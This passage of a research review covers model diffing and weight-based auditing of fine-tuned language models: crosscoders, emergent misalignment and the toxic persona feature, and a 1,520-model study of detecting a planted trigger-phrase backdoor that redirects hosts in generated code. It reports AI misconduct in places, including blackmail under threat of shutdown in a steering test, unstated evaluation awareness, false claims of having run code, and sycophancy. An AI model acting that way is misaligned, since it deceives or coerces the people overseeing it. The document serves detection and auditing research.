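A feature that is identical in both models cancels out of the difference, so it does not contribute to this term, however common it is. The researchers also reserved 20% of the dictionary for shared features and allowed only the other 80% to predict the difference. To make the differences larger, they had each model answer 100,000 prompts and then ran both models on all the answers.

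They tested the method on ten models with quirks like those in the study of average differences. In each, they examined the three features whose lengths differed most between the base and fine-tuned models. Steering with these features strengthened or weakened the trained behaviour, while features from earlier crosscoders had not had comparable effects. The training text included the fine-tuning data by default. An outside auditor may not have that data, but leaving it out did not change the results much.

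Overall, Delta-Crosscoder did about as well as the average difference, which takes much less compute. Delta-Crosscoder's main advantage is that it can separate changes that an average blends together. In models with emergent misalignment, for example, it found one feature for a toxic, sexualised persona and another for apologies and refusals.

### Models with no weight difference

Crosscoders can also compare models with no common ancestor, for which a weight difference is meaningless and none of the genetic methods applies. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B. They divided the dictionary in advance into Llama features, Qwen features and shared features, and let each model use only its own features and the shared ones.

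In this design, the researchers set the base or chat direction of each exclusive feature to zero, so its zero length is no longer evidence that the feature is exclusive. To test exclusivity independently, they fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, steered the first model with a feature and the second with the mapped version, and asked a Claude model how similar the two effects were. The effects of most features from the reserved groups did not carry over to the other model, but those of many supposedly exclusive features from a standard crosscoder did.

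The method found a Qwen feature that controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. In a comparison of two other models, it found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. The crosscoder found these features without being directed to look for politics or copyright. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model, the new design found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but usually produced more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that auditors should accept more false alarms in order to find more of the exclusive concepts.

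Standard crosscoders can also overstate what two models share. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two small networks with different architectures and found many "shared" features whose two directions were almost unrelated. Δnorm compares only the lengths of the directions, so two directions of equal length score 0.5 even if they point opposite ways.

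### Many weights, one direction

The features behind emergent misalignment seem at first to contradict the polygenic picture. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of GPT-4o's base model and looked for features that could make the ordinary chat model misaligned. The most effective was feature 10, which they named the "toxic persona" feature. It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining data, and in real conversations it activates when users try to get round the model's rules by asking the model to play a different character.

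If a single direction can produce the behaviour, it may seem odd to look for thousands of small causes in the weights. But a direction in the activations and a set of weight changes are at different stages of the same process. Take a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W, an input x and a direction d of length 1. When fine-tuning changes W by ΔW, the output moves along d by

Σ dᵢ ΔWᵢⱼ xⱼ

with one term for each of the 16.8 million weights. Suppose every entry of x is 1 or −1, every entry of d is 1/64 or −1/64, and every weight moves by 0.00001. If the signs of the changes are random, the output typically moves by 0.0006 along d. If each sign matches the sign of dᵢxⱼ, it moves by 2.6, about 4,000 times as far. No single weight contributes more than 0.0000002.

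In this example, the behaviour is highly polygenic in the weights and depends on one direction in the activations. This resembles the omnigenic model, in which many peripheral genes act through a few core genes. The coordinated change has rank 1, like the smallest adapters that cause emergent misalignment.

The dictionary came from the base model, so the toxic persona feature existed before anyone trained GPT-4o on insecure code. As with the toxic neurons in GPT-2, fine-tuning seems to have made more use of something already in the model. An auditor who looked only for new features would miss this change.

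Steering shows that a direction is sufficient to cause misalignment, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning worked through that direction. A researcher could measure how much of the behaviour depends on the direction by resetting only the fine-tuned model's component along it to the base value and counting the misaligned answers that remain. If nine tenths of the original misaligned answers disappeared, it would be reasonable to call the direction a core cause.

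*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) ranks features by how much their activity changed and takes the 200 largest increases and 200 largest decreases for each training topic. It removes shifts that come merely from training on that topic, which serves the same purpose as a set of reference fine-tunes. The researchers then choose features by hand, prioritizing descriptions that mention things like jailbreaks, toxic content, manipulation or mockery. This is a sensible way to find features worth steering, but the final list will mostly describe harmful behavior whatever fine-tuning did, so its theme is not evidence about what changed most.

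An auditor could combine the two approaches, though this is only a proposal. The auditor would treat the activity of the toxic persona feature as the trait and calculate the first-order effect of every weight change on it. The activity varies more smoothly than a count of misaligned answers, and it is closer to the weights, just as a cell's haemoglobin level is closer to the genes than a disease is. The feature would label the change, and the weight statistics would show which layers it came from and how many weights contributed.

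### What a name is worth

A feature's name describes the texts that activate it and may not match its effect on the model. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that respond to the word "green" and make green-related words more likely. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature turned out to be about numerical colour codes, and suppressing it changed the model's answer when the researchers asked for the code for green.

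They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. They scored the position of the correct feature from 0 for first place to 1 for last, so random guessing would average 0.5. With only the texts that activate each feature, Opus scored 0.457. When it also saw the words each feature promotes and the later features it connects to, its score improved to 0.355. The groups were deliberately hard, but the results suggest that the activating texts, which are the usual basis for naming a feature, do little to identify which of several similar features affected the answer.

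The same problem arose with several features related to desperation. In a test where an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to blackmail the person responsible, strengthening only one of these features made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail. An auditor who trusted the features' names could have monitored the wrong one. Anthropic describes these results as preliminary.

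Steering can correct a misleading feature name, but it can't reveal a change missing from the dictionary. Diffuse changes are especially easy to miss. Suppose fine-tuning makes 1,000 features 1% stronger. Each would have a Δnorm of about 0.505, so a crosscoder would classify them all as shared, and an auditor who reads only the chat-only list would miss the change. Yet if all 1,000 features promote agreement with the user, the model could become noticeably more sycophantic. In Gemma, the shared features had somewhat longer vectors in the chat model overall, but Minder and colleagues left this group mostly unexplored.

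With enrichment analysis, an auditor could choose a group of features in advance, such as all those related to flattery, and test whether they strengthened more on average than other features with similar activity. Reference fine-tunes would show how large a difference is unusual.

The part of the activations that a crosscoder fails to reconstruct is a bigger problem, because no analysis of the features can recover it. The weight difference leaves nothing out, although most of it is unlabeled.

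### Model diffing in developers' audits

Developers have used model diffing on commercial models, but few examples have been published. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that Anthropic used it for the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5, to track how the model's ability to recognise evaluations developed during training. They also suggest model diffing might have caught the excessive flattery in an April 2025 update of GPT-4o before its release.

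In 2026, Anthropic put more emphasis on translating activations directly into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Like a sparse autoencoder, the pair is trained to lose as little information as possible, but it encodes the activation as ordinary text instead of a list of features.

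Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier paper highlights of May and June*, the audit traced the model's unprompted replies in Russian to malformed fine-tuning data. On 10 of 16 evaluations, it also found signs of evaluation awareness in more than 5% of cases, against a noise level of 4%. On seven of those ten, there was no mention of being tested in the model's written output.

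These tools help an auditor examine one model's internal state in a particular conversation, without comparing it to a base model. They don't directly show what fine-tuning changed or how much of the change remains unexplained, although they can sometimes help trace a behavior to its cause in the training data, as with the Russian replies.

The large laboratories have also become less interested in complete explanations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. It had aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now concentrates more on work likely to help safety immediately or within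 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

Lindsey's reasons are mainly practical. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output is becoming less reliable for catching misbehaviour. Claude and other systems have also been involved in incidents, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, and investigators need to know what was happening inside the model at the time. A full account of what fine-tuning changed, with a figure for how much is still missing, is now a lower priority for the people best placed to produce one, though neither reason implies that sparse features have failed.

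*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses a simpler unit, comparing each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base. This requires no trained dictionary and avoids reconstruction loss. Shone and Dunlap tested the method on models with backdoors, emergent misalignment and preferences learned from unrelated data, and found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons had already learned in pretraining. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, in some cases starting from the weights alone.

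## 1,520 fine-tuned Gemma models: looking for a planted backdoor in the weights

To decide how far to trust an auditing method, an auditor needs to know how often it misses backdoors and how often it wrongly flags clean models. A few successes like Shone and Dunlap's don't establish either rate. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) measured both for a method that works from the weight difference.

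Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, 1,520 times to write code for web requests. Most of the models had no backdoor. In the main backdoor, a secret phrase such as "the Beech trial" makes the model send requests to the wrong host. If the task names billing.northwind.test, the code contacts billing.northwind.invalid instead, which could leak data in a real coding assistant. Bulut planted this backdoor in 48 full fine-tunes by poisoning between 4% and 22% of their training examples. In 47 of them, the backdoor worked on at least 95% of prompts with the phrase and almost never appeared without it.

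### A weight difference on one page

A script condenses each weight difference into a page of 80 rows. For the first 40 rows, it finds the 16 strongest directions of the change in each matrix that writes to the residual stream, adds the MLP neurons that changed most, and lists the tokens that best match these directions. In three models that Bulut used to develop the method, the strongest directions held only 15% to 19% of the squared change in a typical layer's MLP output matrix. In 7 of 17 backdoored development models, "test" and "invalid" did not appear together among the tokens matching the strongest directions.

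The other 40 rows therefore cover the full change in one component, the MLP of the last layer. The script takes 115 tokens from the correct answers to six ordinary tasks. It feeds each token's embedding e, the list of numbers that represents the token at the input, into this MLP in both models and subtracts the outputs:

δ = MLP of fine-tuned model(e) − MLP of base model(e)

It then scores all 262,144 tokens in the vocabulary by how closely each token's output direction matches δ, converts the scores to z-scores, and lists the five highest-scoring tokens. Unlike a sum of first-order effects, δ includes interactions between weights within the MLP. But a single embedding is a rough substitute for real activations, which depend on the rest of the text.

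Ordinary fine-tuning changes the last MLP too, so Bulut made 22 clean reference fine-tunes with the same settings. For the top token in each row, the script calculates

unusualness = (z − average z in the references) / (standard deviation of z in the references)

and treats any standard deviation below 0.5 as 0.5. On one backdoored model's page, the row for "test" shows that fine-tuning raised "invalid" there, with an unusualness of 9.9. None of the 22 references has "invalid" in its top five for that row. The number alone proves little, because when Bulut compared each reference with the others, its most unusual row scored between 5.8 and 14.2. Someone still has to notice that this particular row would change a host name.

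Bulut gave that job to a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This reviewer sees the page, the six tasks and a brief, a few sentences on what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. It reports up to three findings and estimates the probability that the fine-tuned model does something security-relevant outside the brief. The model is flagged if that estimate is above 50%. The reviewer needs the brief because a company might have asked its supplier to move every request to a new domain, and the weights can't show whether it did.

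### What the reviewer found

GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models. It did better when more of the training data was poisoned, catching 29 of the 31 models with at least 11% poisoned examples and 11 of the 16 with 4%.

The reviewer's verdicts depended on evidence of the redirect and on whether the brief allowed it. The reviewer flagged none of the 47 when Bulut removed the rows that showed the redirect, but flagged 41 when Bulut removed the same number of other rows. When the brief allowed the redirect, the reviewer flagged one.

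A third control is less informative. Bulut trained 640 clean models on answers containing ".invalid" hosts, but only for tasks that asked for them, and the reviewer flagged five. This is weak evidence that the reviewer can tell a hidden rule from a familiar word, because "invalid" hardly ever appeared on these models' pages. That is probably because the base model could already write these hosts on request and had little to learn.

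Bulut also compared the reviewer with a short script that searches the same page for a new word in a host name or path. Another test, the output comparison, runs the base and fine-tuned models on the six example tasks with their correct answers. It takes 12 forward passes, uses no trigger, and lists tokens that fine-tuning made at least twice as likely.

| Method | Backdoored full fine-tunes flagged | Clean full fine-tunes flagged | Backdoored LoRA adapters flagged |
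|---|---|---|---|
| LLM reading the weight page | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 | 0 of 48 |
| Script reading the weight page | 40 of 47 | 26 of 320 | – |
| LLM reading the output comparison | 46 of 47 | 1 of 160 | 41 of 48 |
| Script reading the output comparison | 39 of 47 | 10 of 320 | 25 of 48 |

The simple script found as many backdoors as the LLM but raised more false alarms. Bulut had planned a comparison in advance that averaged over several kinds of model and brief. In it, the LLM was 92.8% accurate and the script 88.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Preparing the page evidently contributed more to detection than the LLM's reading of it.

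The output comparison did at least as well as the weight page on full fine-tunes and far better on adapters. It can work without the trigger because the backdoor slightly raises the probability of "invalid" where "test" should come next, even though the model still writes the correct host. The adapters changed only attention matrices, so the last MLP was unchanged and half the weight page was empty. A different page might do better.

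The 85% detection rate applies only to the backdoor that Bulut had in mind when designing the page. The reviewer caught 14 of 16 redirects to a new destination, but only 6 of 15 backdoors that added an extra request and none of 12 that changed one character of the host name. It also caught 2 of 16 models trained on harmful rules that another LLM proposed. In a small repeat on a model with a billion parameters, the reviewer flagged all 9 backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones.

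### How often a flag would be right

Even with a false positive rate of 2.2%, most flagged models will be clean if backdoors are rare enough. Suppose an auditor screens 10,000 models, of which 1% have this kind of backdoor. The method flags about 85 of the 100 backdoored models and about 217 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only 28% of the 302 flagged models have the backdoor.

A flag multiplies the odds of a backdoor by the detection rate divided by the false positive rate, which is about 39 here. If one model in ten had a backdoor, 81% of flags would be right, compared with about 4% if one in a thousand did. When a model is not flagged, its chance of having the backdoor falls from 1% to about 0.15%.

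The error rates are uncertain. The 95% upper bound on the reviewer's false positive rate is 4.07%, which would lower the share of correct flags from 28% to 17%. With the output comparison, that share is 61% at the measured rates, but one false alarm among 160 clean models is compatible with a true false positive rate of nearly 3%, which would reduce the share to about 25%.

Asking the LLM to reread the same page doesn't help much. When Bulut gave it different instructions, it again flagged five of the seven clean models it had wrongly flagged before. Requiring a flag from both the weight page and the output comparison is more promising. Both tests caught 39 of the 47 backdoored models, and if their false alarms were independent, about 98% of the models flagged by both would be backdoored. But an unusual clean model might well set off both tests, so the false alarms may not be independent.

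If 1% of models are backdoored and a method catches 85% of them, its false positive rate would have to be about 0.1% for 90% of its flags to be correct. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would require testing roughly 3,100 clean models without a single false alarm. Until a method has passed such a test, a flag from the weights is a good reason to investigate a model but not strong enough evidence to accuse its supplier.

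### What the references control for

Earlier, Bulut gave an LLM the weights and tools for analysing them. It identified the backdoored model in all 17 pairs when shown a backdoored and a clean fine-tune side by side, but flagged only 2 of 17 backdoored models when judging models one at a time. An auditor rarely has a matching clean model to compare with the suspect one, and reference fine-tunes are the closest available substitute.

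*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) scored every token by how strongly the weight difference in a model's early layers acts on that token's representation. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model ranked the tokens very similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. The scores can therefore be misleading, because they mostly reflect the base model rather than either fine-tune.

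A mismatched training recipe causes false alarms here too. Khilar's method wrongly flagged 2 of 6 clean models trained at a different learning rate. Scaling every weight difference to a typical length removed both false alarms, but zero in six models is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 39%. Bulut tested only references that shared the suspect models' settings.

A clean model can also get high scores when there are few references. Suppose the scores of 49,152 tokens are independent and follow a bell curve. If the auditor knew each token's standard deviation exactly, the largest score in a clean model would be about 4.2. If the auditor had to estimate it from five references, some estimates would be far too small by chance, and the largest score would usually exceed 20. Bulut's minimum of 0.5 limits this problem. An auditor can also score each reference against the others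 to see how large the top score gets in clean models.

### Other ways to read a weight difference

An older approach trains a classifier on the weights of many models, each labelled clean or poisoned. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes such classifiers. They have the drawbacks of prediction across collections of models, and an auditor seldom has a good set of poisoned examples to train on.

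*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the weight difference to monitor a model while it runs. The method takes the 20 strongest directions of this difference in two matrices per layer. For each direction, it records the highest and lowest similarity with the model's activations on ordinary prompts. It flags any prompt whose similarity falls outside this range, then widens the range to include it.

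If ordinary prompts arrive in random order, the nth prompt sets a new high for a given direction with probability 1/n, and a new low with the same probability. With t directions, the false alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so after a million prompts, at most about 0.26% of new ones cause false alarms.

In eight of nine test setups, the monitor caught at least 93% of responses to prompts with a trigger and raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts. In the ninth, it caught 67%, probably because the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI" were common in the ordinary prompts. It also detected between 36% and 95% of questions on topics that models had been trained to forget.

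These rates are for prompts, whereas Bulut's are for models, so they aren't directly comparable. The monitor also can't find a backdoor before someone uses the trigger, and because the range widens after an alarm, it may miss the same trigger the next time. Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions for a more open-ended audit of three public models. They looked at which conversations matched each direction most strongly, and found that several directions in Qwen 2.5 7B involved emoji. When they tested this, Qwen used emoji in 50% of suitable responses, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

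Researchers can also train a model to describe its own weight difference. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, made 4,760 models, each with a favourite topic hidden behind a three-digit code. They trained a LoRA adapter on 4,660 of them so that adding it to a fine-tuned model made the model name its topic. On the other 100 models, the answers for Qwen3 4B scored 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 1.38 for guesses based on asking the same models 20 ordinary questions.

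The topic adapter's skill was narrow, and it scored 1.25 on models that had learned a news story, barely above the minimum of 1. A separate adapter trained to name the secret codes got none of 100 right. Goel and colleagues suspect that working backwards to a trigger is inherently harder than reporting the behaviour it sets off.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used larger models and more varied planted behaviours. They tested their adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that hide a behaviour and have been trained not to admit it. An auditing agent with the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The agent could make ten guesses per model, so these rates are little guide to how reliable any one guess is. The adapter also tends to falsely report behaviours like those in its training set. They list its high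 false positive rate as a limitation, and it means that most of the adapter's reports will be wrong if hidden behaviours are rare.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, don't read the weights at all. They train the suspect model on blatant examples of a bad behaviour while updating only a small random fraction of the available parameters. A model that already has the behaviour somewhere should pick it up more easily. They measure

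recovered share = behaviour score with few parameters trained / behaviour score with all of them trained

An earlier search over many prompts had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it didn't run, but had found no prompts that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters trained, the recovered share was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

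The method also separated five models with planted behaviours from clean controls, which ten kinds of prompting attack had failed to do. It separated seven AuditBench models from an ordinary Qwen3-14B too, but Kane and colleagues had chosen the ones that showed their hidden behaviour most clearly. They don't give error rates. The method also requires examples of a suspected behaviour, so an auditor can't use it to look for behaviours nobody has thought of, as they could with a crosscoder or Bulut's page.

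### One large effect or many small ones

A backdoor is like a rare, damaging mutation that adds little to heritability. Heritability, polygenic scores and enrichment all combine many effects, so a single large effect can go unnoticed.

Suppose an auditor scores 50,000 tokens, and in a clean model the scores are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A backdoor raises one score by 10. The sum of the scores has a standard deviation of about 224, so a change of 10 is too small to detect. The sum of their squares rises by about 100, a third of its standard deviation. But the largest score rises from about 4 to about 10, which is easy to detect.

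If fine-tuning instead shifts all 50,000 scores by 0.05 in a direction the auditor predicted in advance, the largest score hardly changes, but the sum rises by 2,500, or 11 standard deviations. The maximum is therefore better suited to finding a backdoor, and the sum to detecting a diffuse change in disposition, such as a slight general tendency to flatter.

A test for a rare large effect could work like this:

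1. Score every token by how strongly the weight difference acts on it.
2. Standardise each score against clean reference fine-tunes.
3. Take the largest score.
4. Compare it with the largest score of each reference, calculated in the same way against the other references.

Khilar has carried out something close to the first three steps. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two small language models, the top-ranked word was part of the trigger phrase. The method finds a trace of the backdoor, which need not be its cause. When Khilar reset all the weights the method uses, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so those weights are more like a SNP near a causal variant than the variant itself. The method can also fail against an attacker who knows about it.

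Khilar's method is for finding the trigger, while Bulut's page shows only the behaviour the trigger causes. Nobody seems to have combined the two. A combined report that "ledger" is the likely trigger and that "invalid" replaces "test" would give an auditor something specific to try on the running model.

For a diffuse shift, the auditor could compare the whole weight difference with those of models that have a known disposition. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, did this for willingness to follow harmful instructions. They fine-tuned reference models on harmful answers, on refusals and on harmless tasks. For an unknown weight difference Δ, they find the best fit

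Δ ≈ a × (average harmful difference) + b × (average non-harmful difference)

where a and b can't be negative. The score is a/(a + b). They calculate it from sums of products of weight changes, much like the similarities in a heritability estimate for models.

When models were trained on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples, the score rose with the harmful share. The rank correlation between the two was 0.986 to 0.992 in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Even when only 5% of the examples were harmful, the score separated these models from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.995, where 0.5 is guessing. Models trained to refuse the same harmful prompts scored much lower, so the score wasn't simply detecting dangerous topics in the training data. Four to eight references of each kind worked nearly as well as 16.

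For backdoored models, which gave toxic answers only after a trigger, the AUROC was 0.232. This is worse than guessing, because the backdoored models tended to look less harmful than the clean ones. The AUROC rose to 0.721 after Bao and colleagues added backdoored models to the references, but an auditor doing the same would first have to guess what kind of backdoor to imitate.

Dispositions that shift by accident may also be much harder to detect than ones that researchers train deliberately. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face and measured whether each had become safer or riskier in 13 areas, such as fraud and cyberattacks. They then trained an adapter to make the models report these changes. On new models and new areas, the reports were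 right 56.3% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 51.9% for Gemma 3 12B, compared with 48.4% and 51.0% for always giving the most common answer.

An auditor could also test for a diffuse shift without training any bad models, though nobody seems to have tried this. The auditor would choose a smooth behaviour score, such as the average log-probability of agreeing with a user's false claim, then calculate the sum of first-order effects, Σ gᵢΔᵢ, for the suspect model and a set of clean reference models. If the suspect's sum were far above the reference models' range, that would suggest a shift towards flattery.

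Running both models on the same prompts would measure the shift directly, without assuming additivity. The weight calculation would mainly help show where the shift came from. Suppose the effect is above the reference average in 21 of 24 layers. If the layers were independent and equally likely to fall above or below the average, 21 or more would be above it in about one in 7,000 models. But fine-tuning moves layers together, so the auditor would have to make the same count for each reference before treating 21 as unusual.
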